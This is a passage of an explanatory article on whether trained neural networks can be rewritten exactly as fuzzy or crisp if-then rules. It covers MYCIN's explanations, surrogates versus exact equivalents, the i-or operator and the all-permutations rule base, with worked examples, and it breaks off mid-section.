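# Can trained neural networks be rendered as transparent rule-based models?

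## What would it mean to turn a neural network into a transparent rule-based model?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Training adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until the function fits a set of examples. A rule-based model is a list of statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". People can read a short list of rules and work out what the model will do with a new case. They generally cannot do that with a table of weights, which is why critics have long called networks black boxes. But since the 1990s, researchers have proved that certain trained networks compute exactly the same function as certain rule-based models, and some of them have concluded that the label is no longer accurate.

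In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) established an equality between one class of networks and systems of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree. They wrote that, given this interpretation, networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes". In *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, Kolman and Margaliot (2005) argued from a similar equality between a different fuzzy rule base and a standard feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output without loops. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007), they still called black-box character "a major drawback" of networks, and they used the equality to extract knowledge from one.

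### Why people wanted rules

The wish for rules comes in large part from expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of its rules in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and coccus (round) in shape, there is strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

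A doctor could type WHY whenever the program requested a fact. In a session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor's WHY brings up the rule it is applying. The session has already established the organism's stain, rod shape and tolerance of oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule assigns the organism to the enterobacteriaceae family with weight 0.8. HOW traces any of those established facts back to another rule or to the doctor's earlier answer, in which case the screen reads "You said so". The program produced these explanations itself, without a second model. Scott and colleagues write that printing the rules can serve as the explanation when they adequately show why the program acted.

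The feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the research group then realized an English version would partly justify the program's questions to physicians. The justification was only partial because MYCIN stored no reasons for the rules themselves, a gap that *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses. For example, MYCIN could not explain why round gram-negative bacteria point to *Neisseria*.

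Neural networks did not offer even that much. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might not reach their full potential without some means of explanation. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, saw compact sets of symbolic rules as a promising remedy.

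### Networks, rules and fuzzy rules

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = c₀ + c₁·f(z₁) + … + cₘ·f(zₘ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ₁·x₁ + … + wⱼₙ·xₙ.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Each of the m hidden neurons multiplies every input by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b (its bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed curve f, the activation function. The output y is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, plus another bias. Training sets all the w, b and c. Deeper networks feed the values of one hidden layer into another. A network that classifies cases usually has one output per class, and the largest output determines the class.

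Three activation functions matter for what follows. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar S shape but runs from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −4, inputs of 3 and 1 give z = 1, which becomes 0.73 under the sigmoid, 0.76 under tanh and 1 under ReLU. If the first input drops to 2, z falls to −1 and the results are 0.27, −0.76 and 0.

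An if-then rule has an antecedent (the "if" part) and a consequent (the "then" part). Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a short list of rules that an algorithm found in data and that predict whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest; else if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest; else if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest; otherwise predict no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that is widely used in US courts and draws on more than 130 factors.

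In a decision tree, each internal node tests an input (is age below 24?), each branch is a possible result, and each leaf at the end of a path holds a class. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that every path from root to leaf is an if-then rule, with the tests along the path as the "if" part. A tree therefore converts directly into a set of rules, one per leaf.

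In all of these, a condition either holds or fails. In a fuzzy set, things belong to a degree between 0 and 1, which is assigned by a membership function. For example, the function for "hot" could be 0 up to 20 °C and then rise linearly to 1 at 30 °C, so 27 °C would be hot to degree 0.7. "Greater than approximately 2.2" is also a fuzzy set, with membership rising gradually around 2.2 instead of jumping from 0 to 1. *Introduction to Fuzzy Set Theory* explains that ordinary logic is the limiting case in which every degree is 0 or 1.

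The firing strength of a fuzzy rule is the degree to which an input satisfies its whole antecedent. Suppose the antecedent is "the room is hot and the air is humid", with degrees 0.7 and 0.4. If "and" means the minimum, the firing strength is 0.4. If it means the product, the strength is 0.28. The designer chooses the connective, and the choice matters here because Benítez and colleagues obtained their equality by defining a new one.

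Fuzzy systems commonly turn firing strengths into an output in one of two ways:

- In a Mamdani system the consequent is itself a fuzzy set: "if the room is hot, then the fan speed is high". The system cuts or scales the set "high" according to the firing strength, merges the results of all the rules, and reduces the merged shape to a single number, often its centre of gravity.
- In a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system the consequent is a number or a formula in the inputs: "if the room is hot, then the fan speed is 40 × temperature − 300". The system averages the consequents, weighting each by its rule's firing strength.

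At 27 °C that last rule fires at 0.7 and gives a speed of 780. If a second rule, "if the room is cool, then the fan speed is 200", fires at 0.3, the output is (0.7 × 780 + 0.3 × 200) / (0.7 + 0.3) = 606. Some variants sum the weighted consequents without dividing by the total firing strength. Kolman and Margaliot use a Mamdani-type rule base.

### Access and understanding

"White box" has two meanings, and people switch between them when arguing about neural networks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to describe an auditor's level of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and see its outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights, the activations (the values that neurons take on a given input), the gradients (how the output changes as each of these numbers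 changes) and the ability to train the model further.

White-box access does not guarantee that an auditor understands the model. Casper and colleagues value such access partly because it lets auditors apply interpretability tools, which would be unnecessary if seeing the weights were enough. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A model can easily meet one condition without the other. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can print every number in it and still not understand how it works. A five-line scorecard that a company keeps secret would be easy to understand if it were released.

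Kolman and Margaliot asked whether neural networks are white boxes, meaning whether people can understand them. Translating a network exactly into rules can hardly provide access to it, since anyone who derives the rules from the weights already has the weights. The translation is therefore useful only if people can do something with the rules that they could not do with the weights.

### Exact equivalents and surrogates

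A rule set, tree or program is an exact equivalent of a network if it gives the same output as the network for every input in a stated domain. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) defines two trees as equivalent when they give the same output for every possible input, and notes that the definition extends to any two models.

A claim that a rule-based model is equivalent to a network must specify which inputs it covers. Suppose a single neuron has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5, and outputs "yes" when its sum is above zero. If both inputs can only be 0 or 1, the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 then yes, otherwise no" is exactly equivalent to the neuron. The equivalence fails if the inputs can take any value, because at 0.8 and 0.8 the sum is 0.1, so the neuron outputs "yes" while the rule outputs "no".

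Claims that a rule-based model is equivalent to a network depend mainly on mathematical proof, with experiments as a check. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts trained networks into trees and reports identical performance on every data set. On the iris flower data, for instance, both the network and the tree are 77% accurate. Equal accuracy alone would not prove the two models equivalent, because each could misclassify a different 23% of the flowers. The mathematical construction rules that out, and the matching scores are evidence that the software implements it correctly.

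A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate a network, and it matches the network on most inputs but not all. Craven and Shavlik presented an early and influential one in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, submits inputs to the network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree from the results without using the network's weights. In their experiments, the trees were limited to 15 internal nodes. They measured fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. Fidelity was 94.1% on records of 303 heart patients and 85.7% on a DNA task.

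Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with the truth. On the heart data, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the tree 81.8%. A tree that copied an inaccurate network with perfect fidelity would be just as inaccurate. Fidelity also depends on the distribution of inputs. The 94.1% applies to patients like those in the data set, and on a different population the tree might follow the network more closely or much less closely.

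Rules of the same form can make up either an exact equivalent of a network or a surrogate for it. Benítez and colleagues used fuzzy rules for an exact equivalent, whereas *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a compact set of learned fuzzy rules as a surrogate.

### Four questions

Researchers have long used several criteria to judge the rules they extract from neural networks. *Understanding the data*, an overview of the field, lists accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Comprehensibility here combines the length of the rules with the meaning of their terms, and none of the criteria concerns how the network arrives at its outputs. Separating these issues leaves four questions to ask about any rule-based version of a network.

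Researchers can prove that the rules give the same outputs as the network over a stated domain, or measure how often the two agree (the rules' fidelity) over a stated distribution. These two kinds of evidence support very different uses. Rudin objects that a surrogate model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and a user may have no way of knowing which group a particular case falls into.

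An equivalent tree may be too large to use. The tree for the iris network, which had hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, has 114 nodes. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* reports 7,638,684 nodes for a network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, trained to predict forest cover. Rudin argues that if an explanation were completely faithful, nobody would need the original model, which would then count as interpretable. A tree of that size is completely faithful, but its size makes that conclusion doubtful. It is harder to say how small a tree must be. Craven and Shavlik counted nodes and symbols because comprehensibility was "problematic to measure". Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature they surveyed also measured size instead, and they found no real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

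The transparency of a rule set depends partly on whether its terms mean anything to a reader. A doctor can test in a laboratory whether "the organism is gram-negative" and reason about the result. The condition "0.31 × age − 1.7 × pressure + 0.04 × cholesterol is greater than approximately 2.2" is just as definite, but it may not correspond to any medical concept. Even a short rule set can consist entirely of such conditions.

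A rule-based model describes how a network computes if its parts match parts of the network and it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes one of those parts. We can call this property causal correspondence. Rudin gives an example of a surrogate that lacks it. Suppose a recidivism model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that predicts arrest from race could imitate the model fairly well, but a defendant who read it would be misled about how the decision was made. Even a surrogate that always agrees with the network can describe its computation wrongly. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time while another computes n(n + 1)/2. They return the same answer for every n, but a description of the second is a wrong description of the first. This problem hardly arose with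 MYCIN, because the rules on the doctor's screen were translations of the ones the program was running.

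## How can a network be rewritten exactly as fuzzy rules?

A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies an activation function to the sum. A fuzzy rule works in the other order, first assigning a degree of truth to each condition and then combining the degrees. Rewriting a neuron exactly as a rule therefore requires a connective that combines the degrees into the same number the activation function gives for the sum. The right connective depends on the activation function, and some activation functions have none.

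### An easy case: radial basis functions

In a radial basis function network, each hidden unit has a centre, and its output falls as the input moves away from that centre. With the usual Gaussian curve, the output is exp(−d²/s²), where d is the distance from the centre and s sets the width. The squared distance is a sum with one term per input, so the exponential is a product with one factor per input. For example, if the centre is (2, 1) and s is 1, the input (3, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1 + 0.25, and the unit outputs exp(−1.25) = 0.287. The two factors are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−0.25) = 0.779, and their product is also 0.287. The unit is therefore the antecedent of a fuzzy rule, "x₁ is near 2 and x₂ is near 1", with "and" meaning the product.

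Jang and Sun (1993) showed in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* that the two models are equivalent "under some minor restrictions". The network must have one hidden unit per rule, and every consequent must be a constant. The fuzzy sets within a rule must be Gaussian with equal widths, and "and" must be computed as a product. Both models must calculate their output in the same way, as either a weighted sum or a weighted average.

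Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argued that this list was incomplete. They started from a fuzzy system with two inputs, two fuzzy sets per input and four rules, so that each set appears in two rules. The equivalent network has four units whose centres form a grid. Training moves each centre independently, so the centres no longer form a grid. Converting the network back takes eight fuzzy sets instead of four, and if one of the original sets was "hot", the new system has two different definitions of "hot" for the same input. They concluded that each fuzzy set may appear in only one rule, which excludes most fuzzy systems that people build. As an alternative, they proposed keeping the centres on a grid throughout training.

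Jang replied in print that the original paper concerned only the input-output function of the two models, not how they change in training. This seems right, since the system with eight sets is still exactly equivalent to the trained network. But the objection matters, because the rules no longer share a vocabulary, and a proof that the outputs match does not prevent that.

### The i-or operator

Multiplying the separate degrees of a sigmoid neuron's inputs does not generally give the neuron's output. For example, a neuron whose two weighted inputs are 2 and −1 outputs sigmoid(1) = 0.731. The separate degrees are sigmoid(2) = 0.881 and sigmoid(−1) = 0.269, and their product is 0.237.

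Benítez and colleagues solved this by defining a new connective, the i-or ("interactive or") operator, using an idea they called f-duality. If a function f never gives the same output for two different inputs, any operation on its inputs has a counterpart on its outputs. For the exponential, the counterpart of addition is multiplication, which is why radial basis functions are easy to rewrite as rules. For the sigmoid, it is i-or.

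The formula for i-or follows from looking at odds, meaning a degree divided by one minus that degree. If a = sigmoid(u), then the odds a/(1 − a) equal eᵘ. If b = sigmoid(v), its odds are eᵛ. The odds of sigmoid(u + v) are eᵘ⁺ᵛ, which is eᵘ times eᵛ. So adding the weighted inputs multiplies the odds:

odds of sigmoid(u + v) = ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)).

Odds of r correspond to a degree of r/(1 + r). Converting back gives the i-or of a and b:

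sigmoid(u + v) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

In the example, the odds are 7.39 and 0.368. Their product is 2.72, and 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, as required. Any number of odds can be multiplied in any order, so the same operator works for a neuron with a hundred inputs.

Neither "and" nor "or" behaves like this. The table compares i-or with their most common fuzzy versions, the minimum and the maximum.

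| Two degrees | AND (minimum) | OR (maximum) | i-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

A fuzzy AND never exceeds its lowest input degree, and a fuzzy OR never falls below its highest. Under i-or, two high degrees reinforce each other, two low degrees weaken each other, and a high and a low degree compensate for each other. The neutral degree, which leaves the other unchanged, is 0.5 for i-or, 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

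The closest everyday analogy is weighing evidence. Starting from even odds, if two independent clues put the probability of a claim at 0.881 and 0.269, the same formula gives a combined probability of 0.731. This is a sensible way to reach a judgment, but most people don't expect it from a rule containing "or". A reader who takes i-or for an ordinary "or" will think that a rule with degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 holds strongly, when its firing strength is only 0.5.

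### Thresholds, weights and biases

Each degree still needs a description in words. The sigmoid approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no condition is ever completely true. Benítez and colleagues therefore describe the fuzzy set by the point where the degree reaches 0.9. Since sigmoid(2.2) = 0.9, they call the set "greater than approximately 2.2".

The label is a convention and does not affect the calculation. The same set would be labelled "greater than approximately 4.6" with a cut-off of 0.99, and "greater than approximately 0" with a cut-off of 0.5. Oddly, the convention also makes the number 0 "greater than approximately 2.2" to degree 0.5.

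Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, objected that work based on special operators does not show why sigmoids matter so much, and instead interpreted a sigmoid as a sharp rule applied to an uncertain measurement. Suppose a cinema admits anyone aged 16 or over, but the person at the door has to estimate ages by eye. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true age is above the limit rises along an S-shaped curve as the estimate rises. A sigmoid of suitable steepness matches that curve to within 1%. The threshold is then the point where the degree is 0.5, so the set above would mean "greater than 0, allowing for measurement error", which is easier to understand than "greater than approximately 2.2". However, ordinary training does not ensure that the steepness of a neuron's curve matches the real error in the data,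 so this interpretation may not be true of any particular network.

A weight rescales the threshold. For an input x with weight w, the degree is sigmoid(wx), which reaches 0.9 when wx = 2.2. The condition is therefore "x is greater than approximately 1.1" for a weight of 2 and "x is greater than approximately 4.4" for a weight of 0.5. A larger weight also makes the set sharper. With a weight of 2, the degree rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as x goes from −1.1 to 1.1, while with a weight of 0.5, x has to go from −4.4 to 4.4. A negative weight reverses the direction, so a weight of −1 gives "x is less than approximately −2.2".

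A bias is one more term in the sum. It can enter the rule as a condition that does not depend on any input: a bias of −4 contributes a constant degree of sigmoid(−4) = 0.018, which counts heavily against the rule every time. It can also shift the threshold of one of the inputs. Take again the neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −4. Its first input and its bias together give 2x₁ − 4, which reaches 2.2 at x₁ = 3.1. The antecedent is then

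"x₁ is greater than approximately 3.1 i-or x₂ is less than approximately −2.2".

When the inputs are 3 and 1, the two conditions hold to degrees 0.881 and 0.269, and the rule fires to degree 0.731, which is exactly the neuron's output.

But the bias could just as well go with the second input. Since −x₂ − 4 reaches 2.2 at x₂ = −6.2, the antecedent becomes "x₁ is greater than approximately 1.1 i-or x₂ is less than approximately −6.2". For the same inputs, the degrees are now 0.998 and 0.007, but the firing strength is still 0.731. The two versions give the same firing strength for every input. So the network does not determine the thresholds in its rules, and a reader should be careful about treating 3.1 as a critical value that the network has learned.

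### From neurons to a rule base

Each rule's consequent comes from the output layer. If the neuron above has an output weight of 5, its rule ends "then add 5 to y", and at a firing strength of 0.731 it adds 3.66. The output y is the sum of these contributions, as in the additive variant of a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang system. The output bias becomes one more rule, whose antecedent always holds.

Each pair of a hidden neuron and an output neuron gives one rule. A network with 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs becomes 30 rules plus 3 for the output biases, and the number of rules grows only in proportion to the size of the network. But each rule has a condition for every input with a nonzero weight, and the weights differ from neuron to neuron. With 13 inputs, the 10 different antecedents contain 130 fuzzy sets, ten for each input. Andersen and colleagues' complaint about two definitions of "hot" therefore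 applies here too, with ten definitions instead of two.

### The all-permutations rule base

Kolman and Margaliot found a translation that needs no new connective. It applies to a network whose output is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh neurons, such as

f = 1 + 2 tanh(y₁) − tanh(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the hidden neurons' weighted sums, including their biases. The rule base has one rule for every combination of signs, which explains its name, the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. To find a rule's output, replace each tanh by its upper limit, 1, or its lower limit, −1, according to the sign in the antecedent. For instance, the rule for a positive y₁ and a negative y₂ reads "if y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative, then f is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4".

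"Positive" and "negative" are fuzzy sets. A sum y can be positive to degree sigmoid(2y) and negative to degree 1 − sigmoid(2y), which works because the difference between the two is exactly tanh(y). "And" means multiplying the degrees, and the final output is the average of the rules' outputs, weighted by firing strength. At y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0, the first sum is positive to degree 0.731 and negative to degree 0.269, and the second is positive and negative to degree 0.5 each.

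| y₁ | y₂ | Rule's output | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2 | 0.3655 |
| positive | negative | 4 | 0.3655 |
| negative | positive | −2 | 0.1345 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0.1345 |

The firing strengths add up to 1, so the average is 0.731 + 1.462 − 0.269 + 0 = 1.924. The network gives 1 + 2 × 0.462 − 0 = 1.924.

The agreement holds whatever numbers are chosen. The first neuron contributes +2 to the output of every rule in which y₁ is positive, and −2 to the output of every other rule. The rules in which y₁ is positive have a combined firing strength of 0.731 whatever the value of y₂, because the two degrees for y₂ always add up to 1. The other rules have a combined strength of 0.269, so the first neuron contributes 2 × (0.731 − 0.269) = 2 tanh(0.5) on average. The same argument works for each neuron separately, however many there are.

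Other fuzzy sets produce the same result, since the proof requires only that the difference between the two degrees, divided by their sum, equals tanh(y). The bell curves exp(−(y − 1)²/2) and exp(−(y + 1)²/2) also meet this condition. With those sets the antecedents would read "y₁ is about 1" and "y₁ is about −1" instead of "positive" and "negative", so one network again has several exact verbal descriptions.

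The rules' consequents are numbers, but the rule base still counts as Mamdani-type because a fuzzy set can consist of a single number, and the centre of gravity of several such sets is their weighted average. The method therefore uses only standard parts of fuzzy logic.

The drawback is that each neuron doubles the number of rules, so m neurons give 2ᵐ rules, which is 1,024 for 10 neurons and 1,073,741,824 for 30. Reading the rules for 30 neurons at one per second would take 34 years.

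The function itself does not require this growth. Because tanh(y) = 2 sigmoid(2y) − 1, the example can also be written as f = 4 sigmoid(2y₁) − 2 sigmoid(2y₂), with the constants cancelling out. This is an additive system of two rules: "if 2y₁ is greater than approximately 2.2, add 4" and "if 2y₂ is greater than approximately 2.2, subtract 2". At the same point as before, it gives 2.924 − 1 = 1.924. With 30 neurons there would be 30 such rules and perhaps one more for a constant. Each rule in the longer list, however, gives a complete output. When y₁ is 2 and y₂ is −2, the rule with output 4 fires at 0.96 and the network's actual output is 3.89, so one rule nearly accounts for the result. In the additive system, a reader always has to know how strongly every rule fires.

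The two translations also differ in their conditions. Benítez and colleagues break each antecedent into conditions on single inputs, which they then need i-or to combine. Kolman and Margaliot leave the weighted sums intact, so a condition in their rule base might be "2x₁ − x₂ − 4 is positive".

### Which networks the results cover

The theorem of Benítez and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and outputs that are plain weighted sums. The conversion just used extends it to tanh networks. If the output neuron also applies a sigmoid, the rule-based model can apply that sigmoid after evaluating the rules. With several hidden layers, the conditions of later rules refer to the results of earlier ones.

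Kolman and Margaliot (2009), in *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing*, state that every standard network has an equivalent all-permutations rule base, and that every such rule base computes the function of some network. In *Extracting symbolic knowledge from recurrent neural networks* (2009), they apply this equivalence to functions composed of sums of sigmoids, which include the updates of a recurrent network. A recurrent network feeds its hidden values back into itself at each step. They use the equivalence to extract knowledge from one trained to recognize a formal language, a set of symbol strings that obey fixed rules.

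Rules can also be converted into networks, which is useful for design. Kolman and Margaliot (2008), in *A New Approach to Knowledge-Based Design of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the behaviour they wanted as rules and turned the rules into networks. This way they built small modules, such as counters and comparators, which a designer can verify one at a time and then join together. The terms in these rules have a meaning from the start because a person chose them.

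In *Knowledge extraction from support vector machines* (2015), Duenyas and Margaliot extended the method to certain support vector machines, which classify a new case by comparing it with selected training examples called support vectors. If the comparison uses tanh, the score is again a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh terms, one per support vector. The number of rules therefore depends on the number of support vectors, which Duenyas and Margaliot present as an advantage, though it helps only when the machine has few of them.

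Neither method carries over directly to ReLU. The i-or operator exists because the sigmoid never gives two different sums the same output, whereas ReLU gives 0 for every negative sum. If a neuron's weighted inputs are 3 and −1, it outputs 2, and if they are 3 and −5, it outputs 0. But ReLU(−1) and ReLU(−5) are both 0, so a connective applied to the separate ReLU values would receive 3 and 0 in both cases and could not produce both outputs.

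ReLU networks do have an exact counterpart in fuzzy logic, though in a different form. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which "a implies b" has truth degree 1 if b is at least as large as a, and 1 − a + b otherwise. "Not" turns a degree d into 1 − d. The formula "not (a implies b)" therefore has degree max(0, a − b), which is ReLU applied to a − b. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, the degree is 0.3, and if the values are swapped, it is 0. Rational Pavelka logic adds a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1, and Heiman and colleagues connect these constants to a network's weights and biases.

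Their theorem covers fully connected feedforward ReLU networks whose weights and biases are fractions. Every number a computer stores in the usual way is a fraction, so this condition excludes little in practice. The need to rescale the network's values is a more important condition. Degrees of truth lie between 0 and 1 while a network's values can be any size, so the translation maps the range from −k to k onto the range from 0 to 1, with a separate scaling for each k. The formula's truth value is the network's output on the new scale. Earlier results of this kind, which Heiman and colleagues survey, required all of a network's values to lie between 0 and 1 and used a version of ReLU that stops rising at 1. The translation produces a nested logical formula, not a list of if-then rules. ReLU networks can also be converted exactly into decision trees.

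Universal approximation is a weaker result that is easily confused with these exact equivalences. With enough parts, a neural network or a fuzzy system can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, so some fuzzy system comes close to any given network. But *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (2019) points out that two universal approximators need not be functionally equivalent, and that the approximation usually takes a very large number of nodes or parameters. A fuzzy system obtained this way is a surrogate, and its rules need not correspond to any of the network's neurons.

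## What does an exact set of fuzzy rules tell a reader?

An exact translation guarantees that the rules give the same outputs as the network, but people who extract rules usually also want to understand them. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the field, describes the task as generating comprehensible hypotheses in symbolic form. Exact fuzzy rules are symbolic, but they are comprehensible only if a reader can learn something from them that was hard to see in the weights.

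### What the rules make visible

A program can write the rules of Benítez and colleagues in one pass through the weights, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

The rules also show the network's default output, which is the consequent of the output bias's rule. The network gives this value when no other rule fires appreciably. Each rule also shows the direction of each input's influence. For example, if the condition is "x is greater than approximately 3" and the consequent adds to y, raising x raises y through that rule.

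Suppose a network with one input has two rules: "if x is greater than approximately −0.8, add 5" and "if x is greater than approximately 5.2, subtract 5". A reader can see that the output rises and then falls as x increases. If both input weights are 1, the output is 0.24 at x = −6, 4.53 at x = 0 and 0.24 at x = 6. But the wording is a poor guide to where the output falls. At x = 5, the first condition holds and the second apparently does not, so a reader would expect an output near 5. The network gives 0.59, because the second condition already holds to degree 0.88. With many inputs, even the direction of an input's effect is hard to read from the rules, since an input can raise the output through one rule and lower it through another.

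Another advantage is that people can simplify the rules. Kolman and Margaliot give a systematic procedure for this in their book, because the all-permutations rule base can contain too many rules, or rules that are too complicated, for anyone to follow. For example, deleting a tanh neuron with an output weight of 0.05 halves the number of rules and changes the output by at most 0.05, because tanh stays between −1 and 1. If the network classifies cases by whether its output is above zero, the shorter rule base gives the same class wherever the original output was more than 0.05 from zero, but may give a different class for other inputs.

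### Digits on an LED display

Kolman and Margaliot tried their method on a standard benchmark, recognizing digits on an LED display, where each digit is a pattern of seven lit or dark bars. They report that the rule base gave a "symbolic and comprehensible description" of what the network had learned.

The problem suits rules unusually well, because every bar has a plain name and only two states. Seven bars can form only 128 patterns, so a table with one line per pattern would also be an exact equivalent of a network that sees only the bars, in terms anyone understands. An all-permutations rule base also has 128 rules when the network has seven hidden neurons, but its conditions are about weighted sums of the bars. To learn which bars distinguish a 3 from an 8, a reader still has to examine the weights in those sums.

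Setiono and Tanaka (2010), in *Neural Network Rule Extraction and the LED Display Recognition Problem*, returned to the problem with networks they had pruned until few connections were left. These networks could still recognize all ten digits. The rules were crisp, meaning that each condition either holds or fails, and Setiono and Tanaka describe them as simpler and easier to understand than the earlier fuzzy ones. They attribute this partly to the smaller networks. An exact rule base describes one particular network, so its length depends on how many neurons its designer chose as well as on how hard the problem is. The all-permutations method gives 64 rules for a network with six hidden neurons and 8 for one with three, even if both networks classify every digit identically.

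### Conditions that do not fit the data

Benítez and colleagues applied their translation to a network trained on the iris data. One resulting rule contains the condition that the sepal width is "not greater than approximately 137.5". The sepals in the data are between 2 and 4.4 centimetres wide, so the condition, read as ordinary English, is true of every flower.

In the rule, however, the condition is about half true. If the threshold comes from the weight alone, the weight is −2.2/137.5, or −0.016, and a sepal 3 centimetres wide meets the condition to degree sigmoid(−0.048) = 0.488. Since 0.5 is the neutral degree for the i-or operator, the condition barely affects the rule. A reader who takes the words literally will think the flower has passed a test, although this neuron nearly ignores sepal width.

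Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*, repaired this by using fuzzy sets that fit the range of each input and combining them with a new operator. The new operator is necessary because changing the conditions would otherwise change the output. If we replaced the odd condition with "sepal width is less than approximately 3", made sharp enough to distinguish narrow sepals from wide ones, sepal width would strongly affect the firing strength under i-or. To keep the firing strength exactly as it was, the new operator has to cancel this extra influence. The conditions then make sense for real flowers, but the operator now encodes how little sepal width matters, and a reader is less likely to notice this there than in the threshold.

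### Nine conditions at once

The same paper also describes a network that classifies breast tumours from nine features of a cell sample, such as the thickness of cell clumps and the uniformity of cell size. The network has two hidden neurons, and each antecedent has nine propositions, one per feature. It correctly classifies 450 of the 457 training cases (98.468%).

These rules use features that pathologists already grade, so a doctor could check whether each condition points in the medically expected direction and object if one did not. The signs of the weights contain the same information, but it is harder to see at first glance in a table.

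Using the rules on a patient would be much harder. No single condition decides the result, because a strong degree on one feature can offset weak degrees on others. Take nine conditions under the original i-or operator. If six hold to degree 0.6 and three to degree 0.3, the rule fires at 0.47, even though most of its conditions are more true than false. If one of the three weak conditions rises to 0.4, the rule fires at 0.58. The doctor would need a calculator to work this out, and would be repeating the network's own arithmetic. The rules' high accuracy doesn't show that they are readable, because any exact equivalent of the network would have the same accuracy, however obscure it was.

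Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, acknowledge this limit. They start from a principle of Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, that the more complex a system is, the less precisely anyone can analyse it. They infer that there are two ways to explain a network. Approximating it with something simpler improves comprehension but reduces accuracy, while describing it exactly keeps both the complexity and the accuracy and gives the "same comprehension, but with other words". They put the methods of 1997 and 2002 in the exact group, along with Kolman and Margaliot's. C. J. Mantas also co-wrote the 2002 paper, so the criticism applies to some of Mantas's own work.

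The problem is worse for deeper networks. For a network with two hidden layers, a single set of rules from measurements to answer would need conditions nested inside other conditions, and Castro and colleagues found such rules hard to understand. They instead used a separate rule system for each layer and fed the results of each system into the next.

Each link in the chain is as simple as the rules for a shallow network, but the quantities passed from one link to the next have no names. A rule in the second system might begin "if h₃ is greater than approximately 0.8", where h₃ is whatever the third neuron in the first layer computes. MYCIN also chained its rules, but a doctor could follow the chain because the intermediate results were medical conclusions, such as the family an organism belongs to. With layers of 10 and 5 neurons, the second system would have up to 50 conditions, all of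 them about quantities like h₃.

### Two rules for any classifier

Mantas and colleagues also prove a theorem that makes exact equivalence look surprisingly cheap. Let h(x) be the output of a network that sorts cases into two classes, with positive values meaning yes and negative values meaning no. The network is then equivalent to this rule base:

- If h(x) is positive, then yes.
- If h(x) is negative, then no.

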